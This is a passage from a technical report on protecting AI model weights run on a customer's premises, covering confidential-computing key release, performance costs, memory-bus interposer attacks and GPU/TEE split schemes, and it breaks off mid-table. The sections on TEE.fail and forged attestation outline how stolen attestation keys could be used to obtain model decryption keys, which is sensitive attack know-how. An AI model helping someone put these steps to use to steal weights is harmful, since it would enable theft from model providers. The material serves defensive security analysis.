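7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted link and begins to accept prompts.

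Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to keep the host from intercepting the model key in step 6. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed report. The key server encrypts the model key with that public key, and only the virtual machine holds the private key that can decrypt it. The bank's network can therefore carry the message without exposing the model key.

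### Withdrawing the key, and networks without a connection

The provider can later disable the key. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, decryption should then fail during boot or start-up. A machine that is already running has the weights in memory, so disabling the key does not by itself stop it. A bank that fell out with its provider could presumably keep the machine running for months. The provider could guard against this by building an image that repeats attestation every few hours and shuts down if the check fails, but a network fault could then take the bank's service offline.

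An isolated network makes it harder to verify the hardware and to withdraw access. The verifier needs reference values for the GPUs' firmware and current information on revoked certificates, and NVIDIA supplies both through online services. For networks without a connection, NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* advises storing the reference values in advance. The stored data eventually expire, and attestation then fails until someone brings in a fresh set. Between updates, the verifier would not detect that NVIDIA had revoked a certificate. The provider also can't disable a key on a server it can't reach, although it could issue keys or approvals that expire.

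The key server must also be inside the isolated network. An administrator who can edit its release policy can approve a different virtual machine that writes the decrypted weights to a disk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a cloud version of this attack, in which a thief who takes over the provider's administrator account at a cloud company can find the encrypted weights in storage, change one policy and decrypt them.

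They compare three places for the key server. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient but exposes the provider to that attack. A server on the provider's own machine removes that risk, but the provider must build the server securely and protect its connection to the virtual machine. A key server inside a trusted execution environment can generate the key and keep it there, but this option is the hardest to engineer because some of these environments have no permanent storage. They also suggest connecting the key server only when a machine needs to decrypt the model. That would suit the bank, which should rarely need to restart the model.

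In NVIDIA's example, the security company Fortanix supplies the attestation and key services, either online or on the customer's premises. The model provider controls the key policy even when the customer controls the machines. On an isolated network, the provider would therefore need a way to stop the customer's staff from changing the policy on a server in their building.

### Who controls what

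NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns each party its own controls and lists what that party should never obtain. For the bank, the main roles are as follows.

| Party | Controls | Should not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, disk image, policy for releasing the key | Access to the bank's systems, stored data or operational logs |
| Bank, as owner of the data | Who may use the service, which data go in, how long to keep outputs and logs | Readable weights, model keys or details of the model |
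| Platform operator (the bank's IT staff or a contractor) | Machines, firmware, network, storage and monitoring | Readable weights, model keys or the contents of running memory |
| Key-release authority | Approved values, verifier settings and the key server | By default, administrator rights over the host or virtual machine |

NVIDIA's design relies on the platform operator for availability and does not try to stop the operator from switching the machine off or cutting its network connection. The design is also not meant to protect against side channels, physical attacks or a compromised key-release administrator. The host may therefore still infer the model's rough dimensions from side channels such as memory traffic or power use.

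For the bank, the more worrying exclusion is a malicious disk image from the provider. The provider's program reads the client files and could send them out through any connection the bank allows. The serving program could also log prompts by mistake. Attestation confirms only that the approved image is running, not that it keeps the files and prompts private.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose letting all parties inspect the source code of the program inside the protected environment. The provider could still add something if it compiled the program alone, so they recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results are bit-for-bit identical. If that isn't possible, specialists can compare the compiled program with the source, or the parties can use a program that a third party has built and checked.

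This openness conflicts with keeping the architecture secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic address this by making the program a generic loader, which contains nothing specific to the model and receives both the architecture and the weights in encrypted form. Anyone can then read the loader without learning about the model, and the provider can use it for many models. This should work well for a model built from standard parts. However, a new kind of attention often needs custom GPU code to run quickly. The provider would have to either reveal that code or deliver it encrypted, which would exclude it from inspection.

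NVIDIA asks for less disclosure. In its view, the parties can usually agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections and logging rules without full access to each other's source code, though high-assurance deployments may still require a source review or an outside audit. The bank would then trust the provider or an auditor, and rely on its own firewall to limit where the virtual machine can send data.

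### An open format for the release rules

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the exchange that NVIDIA's documents illustrate with one example on NVIDIA hardware. The provider signs a list of conditions, and the weights remain encrypted until the receiving machine presents evidence that it meets them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the check. A protected program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The CPU, and the GPU if the conditions require it, return signed evidence that covers the challenge, a measurement of the program and a key for the reply. The broker checks the signatures, certificates and revocation status, then encrypts the model key so that only that program can decrypt it.

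The company published a test suite of 91 checks. All of them pass, but they use synthetic evidence signed under made-up root certificates instead of those of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the supposedly protected program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder in place of a real key. The passing tests therefore show that the code follows its own rules, but not that a bank's server would produce evidence the broker accepts or that administrators can't access the server's memory.

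OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence, but a provider would still need to repeat the test on the machine it plans to use. Even then, Pogorelec notes, a valid signature from an uncompromised chip looks the same as one from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key.

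### Speed

This method does not inherently change the model's answers, because the processor and GPUs still do the same arithmetic with the same weights. It does slow the model down, by about 1% to more than 100% in published measurements.

| Test | Hardware | Model | Serving software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | SGLang with patches | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | vLLM | 4.4–7.5% |
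| Verma and Drean | One B300 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | vLLM without adaptation | 11–22% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 | vLLM without adaptation | 30–48% |

NVIDIA compared the same B300 system with confidential mode on and off, inside a virtual machine that used Intel TDX. It tested seven levels of traffic, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, and had the model write 1,024 tokens for each request. Across those levels, the loss averaged 4.9% with 1,024-token prompts and 2.8% with 8,192-token prompts. With a 7.5% loss, the bank would need to buy about 8% more GPUs to handle the same traffic. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token, but its results table doesn't include that measurement.

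Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested the H100 independently of NVIDIA, although Intel contributed money and hardware to their study. Their result was close to NVIDIA's own figures, but for a model small enough to fit on one GPU. They also ran Llama 2 without a GPU, on a server with two Intel processors. On one processor, SGX added 5–6% overhead and TDX added 6–11%. Across both processors, TDX added 12–24% and SGX up to 230%, largely because the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory. They found that using only processors could be cheaper than a confidential H100 for a small model with few users, but the bank's model is far too large for that.

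Verma and Drean explain much of the difference between NVIDIA's low figures and their high ones. GPU arithmetic runs at nearly full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from communication, and with standard serving software the main processor may send hundreds or thousands of commands for each token. Confidential mode raises the time per command on a B300 from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single instruction, which vLLM already does by default.

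Another delay comes after each token, when the main processor reads the new token from the GPU. Normally the processor can prepare the next step during the transfer, but in confidential mode it may have to wait. The patched version of SGLang moves this wait to a separate worker so that the main program can continue. With such software changes, Verma and Drean measured an increase of only about 1% in the time between tokens.

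Communication between GPUs is harder to speed up. When a model is too large for one GPU, the GPUs typically exchange partial results twice per layer, and each exchange takes about 10 to 15 microseconds longer in confidential mode. For the hypothetical 60-layer model, 120 exchanges would add 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds per pass, or 6–9% if a pass normally takes 20 milliseconds. Verma and Drean found a similar delay on Hopper, which does not encrypt the links between GPUs, so they attribute it to NVIDIA's firmware rather than encryption.

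Because many of these delays are fixed, they matter less when the GPUs process many requests together. On unadapted software, Kimi K2.6 took 118% longer per token with one short request at a time, and 49% longer with 32 long requests at once. NVIDIA's published results start at four simultaneous requests, so they leave out the single-request case. A bank with a few loan officers using the model would probably see a larger slowdown than one that processes thousands of documents overnight. Speculative decoding, a popular way to speed up a model, has a small model guess several tokens ahead for the large one to check. This requires extra communication, and on a single Blackwell GPU it roughly tripled the slowdown, to about 70%.

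Confidential mode also slows start-up, because data move from the main processor to a B300 at 15 gigabytes a second, compared with up to 56 in ordinary mode. Sending a terabyte of weights over one link would take 67 seconds instead of 18, which hardly matters for a machine that seldom restarts.

### How much work the method demands

NVIDIA advertises "no code changes" on its product page and says that a few keystrokes are enough to secure a workload. In the page's FAQ, it says more narrowly that many supported workloads need no change to the application, but that the infrastructure must follow a supported configuration. A provider can run unmodified vLLM in confidential mode, but based on the speed tests, it may then need nearly twice as many GPUs at light traffic.

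The provider does most of the specialist work. It builds the locked-down image, adapts the serving software and writes the release policy. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list dozens of programming functions that do not work in confidential mode, including some for locking data in place in the main processor's memory and for timing GPU operations. NVIDIA's profiling tools are unavailable in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, so the bank cannot use them to study the model, but the provider also has more difficulty diagnosing slow performance.

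The bank cannot use its existing servers unless they have supported processors and GPUs, the right firmware settings and recent system software. The standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux, lack the functions that a host needs for TDX or SEV-SNP. Ubuntu had added both by version 25.10. Staff who are used to installing the GPU driver on the host should not do so here, according to NVIDIA's operations guide, because the host would then take the GPU away from the virtual machine.

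The bank and the provider have to coordinate updates for as long as the service runs. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* covers a related design for Kubernetes, a system that manages groups of programs. After a change to firmware, drivers, the host's kernel or the serving program, the appendix requires new approved measurements before the key is released. If the bank's staff installed a firmware update without telling the provider, the model might not start again until somebody approved the new measurements. Delaying the update would avoid this but leave a known security flaw in place for longer.

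Failures are also hard to investigate, because operators cannot log in to the virtual machine. They can see temperatures, memory use, error messages and the number of requests. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows them to restart or replace the machine in an emergency, without giving them keys or a way past the provider's restrictions. In return, the provider needs no permanent login to the bank's systems, so the method meets that part of the definition of low-touch.

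Model size may be a greater obstacle than labour. NVIDIA and Fortanix validated their example on servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which encrypt their memory traffic. Each server has about 816 gigabytes of GPU memory, too little for a trillion weights at one byte each. The bank would have to compress the weights further or use eight B300s, which have enough memory but apparently do not encrypt it. NVIDIA's *Scope* also leaves out managing fleets of virtual machines and fine-tuning, so a bank that wanted to train the model on its own files would need a different design.

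The method requires fairly little work from the bank if the server is supported, the provider has already adapted its software, and updates are few. For a provider starting with its first customer, it is a substantial engineering project. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential mode to protect closed models on customers' premises, and that Fortanix and the speech-recognition company Deepgram do too.

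## How hardware protection fails when the attacker owns the machine

Key release keeps the weights from an administrator who has only software access, but the bank's staff can also open the server. In October 2025, researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's memory and processor, can defeat the attestation that key release depends on. Intel and AMD say their processors don't protect against such attacks.

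### Why a customer is a harder opponent than a cloud administrator

A cloud administrator who wanted to tamper with a server would have to enter a guarded hall, find the right machine among thousands and work on it unnoticed. The cloud company has its own reasons to prevent this, since one proven theft could drive away many customers. The bank keeps its server in its own building, where it decides who enters the room and who watches the cameras. It can switch the machine off for a week and claim that it is under maintenance, and it can buy a second server of the same type to practise on.

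The provider would see little of a physical attack. It can use attestation to check which hardware and software are running, but not where the machine is or who is near it. If the service pauses, the provider cannot tell whether a technician is replacing a fan or attaching a probe.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that manufacturers design trusted execution environments for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, yet many users choose this hardware precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. A developer whose closed model runs on a customer's premises is one such user. NVIDIA excludes "a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, side channels, or physical attack" from what its design covers.

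### Three attacks on the memory bus

A server's main memory consists of removable modules that exchange data with the processor over a memory bus. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot and can record or alter the traffic. Two research groups published three attacks that use interposers.

| Attack | Memory type | Processors | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
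|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel, third-generation Xeon | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel with SGX, AMD with SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory, false attestation on AMD |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel, fifth-generation Xeon; AMD, Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for SGX and TDX, signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

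Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. They built its interposer from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and extracted a machine's key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and KU Leuven developed Battering RAM. The universities' announcement says the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. Battering RAM also bypasses the software fixes that Intel and AMD issued after an earlier attack by the same team.

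TEE.fail matters most for the bank because it attacks DDR5 memory, which current servers use. Earlier work had put the price of a memory interposer and its supporting equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated signal recorder. They used it to extract attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update and that Intel's service rated as fully trusted.

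### How encrypted memory leaks

These processors encrypt each block of memory using only the key, the address and the data, so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus both times. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, identifies this as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

Suppose a program stores a secret answer, yes or no, at one address five times, and an observer records the ciphertexts 7C, 7C, 19, 7C and 19. The observer can't decrypt 7C but knows the first, second and fourth answers were the same. If the observer also knows the third answer was "no", they can work out all five.

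This would not directly expose the model's weights. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and a block of 16 one-byte weights has 256¹⁶ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values, too many for anyone to compile into a dictionary. Cryptographic keys are more vulnerable because signing software typically splits a secret number into small pieces and uses each piece to choose an entry from a short table. A four-bit piece selects one of only 16 entries, so an observer who can recognise the entries' ciphertexts learns the secret number one piece at a time.

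Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key in this way from a single signing operation. The arithmetic of the signature explains why one is enough. The signature s on a message with hash h satisfies, in arithmetic modulo a fixed number,

s = (h + r·d) ÷ k

Here d is the permanent private key, k is a random number that the software uses once, and r is a public number computed from k. Anyone who learns k can compute d = (s·k − h) ÷ r, because s, h and r are all public.

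Battering RAM exploits a related gap. The processor encrypts memory but does not check that the data it reads back are unaltered and current (Keysight, 2025). The interposer makes two addresses refer to the same memory cell, so an attacker can put old ciphertext back or move it elsewhere, and the processor decrypts it as usual.

Intel's older version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption also varied with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Restoring it at that scale would require a new encryption engine in the processor.

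### What a stolen attestation key opens

A key server sends the model key to any machine whose signed report matches the provider's policy. With a stolen attestation key, the bank could forge a report that names the approved virtual machine and includes a public key whose private half the bank holds. Because the signature would be valid and the values would match, the key server would encrypt the model key for the bank. The bank could then decrypt the weight files on an ordinary computer, without probing the memory that holds the weights.

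The provider would normally also demand evidence from the GPUs. Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own, without having to break the GPU's cryptography. Software in the confidential virtual machine is supposed to collect this evidence from the GPUs attached to it, but if the processor's report is forged, nothing guarantees that this software is running. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running two unprotected applications, one of them an interface to a language model.

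A stolen key can do damage beyond the machine it came from. If the provider's policy accepts any fully updated Intel processor, a key from one second-hand server will satisfy it. The thief would not have to be a customer, and would need only a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server. A dishonest host could also show the bank a forged report and then read its prompts. The WireTap researchers warned that a stolen key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

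The Secret blockchain shows the risk of copying one key to many sites. Every computer that validates its transactions keeps the same master key in protected memory, so Chuang and colleagues had to attack only one computer to break the confidentiality of the whole network. A model provider would face a similar risk even if it encrypted each customer's copy of the weights under a different key, because a thief who decrypted any one copy would have the model.

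AMD's design gives partial protection because it keeps attestation keys in a separate security processor, whereas Intel's pass through main memory. On AMD's Zen 5 chips, Chuang and colleagues therefore extracted signing keys from a program inside the virtual machine. Extracting keys this way may still be enough to steal a model, because the virtual machine uses a temporary private key to receive the model key. The researchers did extract a private key used for such exchanges, but from a protected program on Intel hardware.

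Their demonstrations did not include stealing a closed model's weights, but the remaining work was the routine task of decrypting a file with its key.

### The manufacturers' replies, and an attack without a probe

In response to the two DDR4 attacks, Intel cited its 2021 publication, which said that this type of memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against physical attackers. It declined to register the findings as vulnerabilities, but recommended an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode is unlikely to stop TEE.fail, because TEE.fail only reads data on the bus and doesn't change it.

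Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms and maintains the company's earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the encryption engine of existing processors through an update. In September 2026, Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

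The replies are consistent with what both companies had promised. They are also fairly reassuring for a cloud customer, because the cloud company guards the building. But a provider whose model runs in the bank's basement is left without a remedy, because the bank guards that building and is the party the provider wants protection from.

An attack from May 2026 doesn't even require opening the case. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their attestation keys. They used only software. AMD had designed the derivation so that a flaw in old firmware could not endanger newer versions. The chip starts from a root secret and applies a one-way hash function H repeatedly:

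secret for version n − 1 = H(secret for version n)

The root corresponds to version 255, so firmware version 20 receives a value that the chip has hashed 235 times. Someone who breaks version 20 can compute the secrets of all earlier versions, but can't reverse the hash to get the secret of version 21. Someone who obtains the root can compute every version's secret and sign reports for any version.

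Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a firmware flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then found that the chip protects the stored root against reading but not properly against writing, and used this weakness to recover the root. The attacker must be able to replace the server's firmware. Shen and Qin did this through the remote-management controller, which the bank's administrators could access.

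When the second flaw was reported, AMD replied that one of its experts saw no need for action because the attack depends on the earlier flaw. This is not very convincing, because AMD addressed the earlier flaw by letting customers check the firmware version through attestation, and a stolen root secret makes that check worthless. A provider can avoid this particular attack by refusing to release keys to Milan processors.

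### Side channels

Researchers had been attacking confidential virtual machines with software for years. Shen and Qin's survey covers attacks in which the hypervisor pauses a virtual machine after each instruction, watches its encrypted memory change, or reads the processor's performance counters and power use. One of these attacks, CipherSteal, targets the input data of neural networks in protected hardware, which would concern a bank that used an outside host. AMD's recent processors hide the encrypted memory and the counters from the hypervisor, but TEE.fail got around the memory protection by reading the same ciphertext from the memory bus.

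Programmers usually protect cryptographic software by making its running time and memory accesses independent of the secret. The AMD program from which Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys already did this. This did not protect the keys, because the values the program wrote still depended on the secret.

So far, attackers have found it easier to extract keys and the outlines of a model's architecture through side channels than to extract its weights. An attacker who has the machine has a better chance, because they can record electromagnetic emissions close to the chip, where recordings are best, and repeat the recordings for months. *Kraken* improves on earlier methods of this kind by modelling how a GPU processes threads in groups, which describes the GPU's energy use more accurately.

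### Bugs inside the boundary

An attacker can steal the model even when the hardware works as intended. The serving program inside the confidential virtual machine has to read requests that the bank writes. If a malformed request triggers a bug that lets the sender run code, that code runs inside the protected area, which also holds the decrypted weights. Attestation would not reveal the intrusion, because it measures the software at startup and not later changes to it.

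Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that attackers can get in through the program's network clients as well as through prompts. These clients do things like look up addresses or contact the key server, and an attacker on the host can pose as the server and send malicious replies. They also warn that if the virtual machine can decrypt weights while it allows debugging, the host can probably read the weights too. They advise starting from an empty image, adding only the libraries the model needs, and auditing each one.

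The host also supplies some of what the virtual machine reads at start-up, including tables that describe the hardware. Shen and Qin describe a 2025 attack, BadAML, that exploits these tables. The tables can contain instructions, and the start-up measurement does not cover them, so a malicious host could inject code into the virtual machine's kernel. More measurement and stricter isolation can stop known attacks of this kind, but the provider must then also remove the old, vulnerable version from its release policy, or the bank could still start it.

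### A compromised key-release administrator

Someone who can edit the release policy can decrypt the model without a probe or a bug. An attacker might trick this person, steal an access token from their computer or recruit them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key server to track down illicit uses.

The provider can defend itself better against a malicious administrator than against a probe, since the administrator may well be its own employee. It could require two people to approve each change and delay new policies by a day so that others can object. On an isolated network, the key server is in the bank's building, so a stolen attestation key or physical tampering could threaten it as well.

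### Scattering the weights in GPU memory

The GPU's high-bandwidth memory has no slot for an interposer, but Jain and colleagues warn that hardware probing or a firmware flaw could still expose the unencrypted weights stored there. Their system, CloakLM, is meant to make a raw copy of the memory useless.

CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order, so their positions in memory no longer reveal their sequence. It also spreads each tensor over distant pages of physical memory and can move the pages again while the model runs. It fills the idle capacity of the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, leaving an attacker less bandwidth for copying data. The GPU translates addresses as usual, so the model can still access its weights. Implementing this takes about 300 lines of code in the serving software.

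Jain and colleagues tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

| Measurement | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Address ranges on adjacent physical pages | 91–96% | About 2% |
| Model rebuilt from a memory copy within eight hours | Up to 11 gigabytes | Not even 64 megabytes |
| Time to copy 48 gigabytes over PCIe | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from PCIe traffic | About 90% | About 50% |

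The classifier chose between two categories, so 50% is no better than chance. The researchers had no PCIe interposer, so they recorded the classifier's traffic in software and replayed it.

The slowdown was small. Rearranging the pages took between 1.5 and 3 seconds and did not slow answers when the system did it once every 1,500 passes. The meaningless traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte, or about 18 minutes for a one-terabyte model if that rate held at that size.

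The protection figures are based on a fairly simple attacker who reorders memory segments by trial and error. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 two-megabyte pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. A better attacker might not need to search through complete orders. Weights from the same tensor may have similar statistics, which could show which pages belong together. If the model is a fine-tuned version of an open one, the attacker could also compare each page with the public original. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may find ways around the scattering, and describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

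CloakLM is meant to stop attackers outside the serving machine, such as another tenant of the data centre or someone tapping a cable. On an ordinary server it would not stop the bank's administrators, who can look up where each page went. A provider could prevent that lookup by running CloakLM inside a confidential virtual machine, where CloakLM would also add some protection against a probe on the GPU. It would not stop a thief who forged an attestation report, because the thief would decrypt the original file, in which every tensor is complete and labelled.

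### Registers, guarded rooms and shorter leases

Since the processors can't resist an interposer, several proposals try to establish who has physical access to them. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its processor's unique identifier, and a verifier checks that this certificate and the attestation report name the same chip. A key stolen from another server fails this check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a different chip. The check takes about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD has one for registered cloud companies.

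The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members check the machines in person or use tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each entry. This takes more work than TEE Anchor but requires less trust in any single organisation.

A register would help the provider considerably against outsiders. The provider could release keys only to the eight or ten processors it had sold the bank, so a thief with a second-hand server would get nothing. The register would achieve little against the bank, because the approved processors are in the bank's basement. Sakurai's design assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the organisation's machines, and leaves their security to the organisation.

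The provider would therefore need some control over the room. An independent data centre could guard the servers, but the bank's rule requires client files to stay in its own building. The servers could instead sit there in a locked rack with seals. Seals reveal an intrusion only when somebody inspects them, and the weights may be gone by then. A case that erases its keys when opened would act in time, unless the attacker can disable the sensor. But the provider would then have to visit to replace a faulty memory module, and if only the provider may touch the rack, the arrangement is close to a service run by the provider.

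Short-lived keys are a cheaper defence. Once someone notices that an attestation key has been stolen, the provider can refuse renewal, which limits how long the stolen key remains useful. But this can't recall weights the thief has already decrypted, and one successful request is enough to obtain them.

### How much protection a commercial secret needs

RAND, a US research organisation, has defined five security levels for model weights, and the top two are relevant to models with dangerous capabilities. SL4 is meant to resist leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 to resist the most capable nation-states. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels when available.

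Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what RAND demands of the hardware and software:

- The trusted execution environment includes protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates in this environment and stays there.
- Auditors have examined the code inside, and somebody has signed it in advance.

A careful provider could meet the requirements for audited code and for keys, though meeting the one for keys would require a key server inside a trusted execution environment, not an ordinary key service. Current Intel and AMD servers do not meet the requirement for physical protection, as their makers' own statements confirm. For SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts to search for unknown flaws in every component. A provider that considers its model dangerous enough for either level should not put it on a customer's premises with today's hardware protection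 alone.

Most commercial secrets need less. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, asks only that the hardware make reading protected data "not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether theft is viable depends on more than the price of an interposer. A rational thief would go ahead if

V > C + p·L

where V is the value of the model to the thief, C the cost of the attack, p the chance of getting caught and L the resulting loss. Suppose the attack costs $500,000, mostly for specialists. A bank that saved $5 million in licence fees but ran a 5% risk of losing $500 million in fines, lawsuits and business would face an expected cost of $25.5 million, so theft would make no sense. A competitor that hired the servers through a shell company might gain $200 million and risk only the shell.

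On these made-up but plausible figures, doubling the cost of the attack with CloakLM or a better lock would not change either decision. The provider would do better to choose its customers carefully and raise the chance of tracing a leak. The argument for relying on deterrence is weakest for a bank employee, who could sell the model without bearing the bank's losses. But the bank also wants to stop that employee, so its cameras and locks help protect the provider's model.

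## Splitting the model between a trusted processor and an untrusted GPU

Key release works best with a GPU that has a confidential mode, but much of the hardware in use lacks one. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mature support is largely confined to NVIDIA's recent server chips. Processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE) are more common, but a large model runs badly on one. The first version of Intel's SGX offered about 128 megabytes of protected memory, and a single grid of weights in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up 112 megabytes. Newer TEEs have many gigabytes, but a processor still multiplies grids of numbers far more slowly than a GPU.

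Partial shielding is a compromise in which the TEE runs a small part of the computation and an ordinary GPU does the rest on disguised numbers. If it worked, the bank could run the provider's model on GPUs it already owned.

### Shielding a few layers

Early designs ran the layers considered most sensitive in the TEE and left the others readable on the GPU. If two layers of a 60-layer model were shielded, the host could copy the other 58 and would only have to replace those two. Huang and colleagues' replica of a model with a secret top layer suggests this is feasible. If the provider had fine-tuned an open model, the host could start with that model's versions of the missing layers. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) add in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that the approach makes poor use of the GPU. Shielding more layers would protect more of the model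 but move more work to the slow trusted processor.

Splitting the model still makes sense when the secret part is small. In *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*, Cai, An and colleagues (2025) put only a company's fine-tuned additions in the TEE and ran the rest of the model on an unprotected GPU. On models of about a billion parameters, this was 8 to 12 times faster than the alternatives they tested, including running everything in a processor's TEE. This split suits a company that has tuned an open model, since the host could download the rest anyway. It wouldn't help the bank's provider, which wants to hide all trillion parameters.

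### Mask, offload, restore

To use the GPU for every layer, designers rely on a property of multiplication. Let a be a list of activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and let W be a grid of weights. The TEE draws a list of random numbers m, called a mask, and the three steps are:

1. The TEE sends a + m to the GPU.
2. The GPU returns (a + m)W, which equals aW + mW.
3. The TEE subtracts mW and is left with aW.

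The two-neuron layer from the beginning had weights 2 and −1 for one neuron and 0.5 and 3 for the other. For the input (4, 1), the result before adding biases is (7, 5). With the mask (3, 7) added to the input, the GPU receives (7, 8) and returns (6, 27.5). The trusted processor then subtracts the mask's effect, mW, which is (−1, 22.5), and gets (7, 5) again.

A system called Slalom introduced this pattern in 2019 to hide the data. Designers convert the activations to whole numbers and calculate modulo a large prime, so that a random mask makes every possible masked value equally likely. This is a one-time pad, which hides the activations perfectly as long as the TEE never reuses a mask.

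Masking fails for non-linear steps. Suppose the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the activation is −3 and the mask is 5. The correct result is 0, but the GPU would receive 2 and return 2, and subtracting the mask's effect of 5 would give −3. These steps therefore have to stay in the TEE, so the data cross between the two processors several times per layer. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this switching as a major source of delay.

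Splitting the model can add a delay much longer than the computation itself. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, timed three schemes on one layer of BERT, a small language model. The layer took 0.86 to 0.92 seconds, of which the GPU worked for only 5 or 6 milliseconds and the rest was spent disguising the data, moving them and restoring the results. This was a Python prototype, so better engineering would reduce the delay considerably.

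### Three ways to disguise the weights

Masking the activations does nothing for the provider, because the GPU still holds a readable W. *TransLinkGuard* (2024) hides the order of the weights. In the toy layer, the first activation multiplies the weights 2 and 0.5, and the second multiplies −1 and 3. If the provider swaps these two rows of the grid, the layer gives wrong answers unless someone also swaps the activations from (4, 1) to (1, 4). For a secret permutation ρ,

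(aρ)(ρᵀW) = aW

where ρᵀ reverses the shuffle. At one point in each layer of the smaller Llama 3, the list has 14,336 activations. The number of possible orders has more than 53,000 digits, so nobody can try them all.

The GPU can run most of a layer without the TEE, because each part outputs its activations in the order the next part needs. The exception is the last weight matrix, W, in the feed-forward part. The activations a reach it in their ordinary order, and the TEE has to shuffle them with a permutation ρ. A host that saw the activations before and after the shuffle could work out ρ, so the TEE first adds a mask m and sends the GPU (a + m)ρ. The GPU multiplies this by the shuffled matrix and returns aW + mW, and the TEE subtracts mW to get aW.

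*SLIP* (2024) splits each grid in two using singular value decomposition, which writes the grid as a sum of simple patterns in order of importance. In language models the importance falls off quickly, so a few patterns account for much of what the grid does. SLIP keeps those on a secure machine, which can be a TEE or a cloud server, and gives the host the rest. It also masks the activations. The follow-up *SLIP-SEC* (2025) presents a formal proof that the host learns nothing about the model beyond what it could learn from queries. The proof does not cover side channels, weak random numbers or attacks on the network.

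Soter uses a much lighter disguise. It multiplies an operation's weights by a secret number μ, lets the GPU calculate μaW, and has the TEE divide the result by μ. With μ = 3, the weights 2 and −1 become 6 and −3. Their ratio is unchanged, so the host needs only one number per operation to recover the weights.

| System | What the host has of the weights | Activations on the GPU | How the TEE restores the result |
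|---|---|---|---|
| TransLinkGuard | All values, in shuffled order | Readable, except at one masked step per layer | Subtracts the mask's effect |
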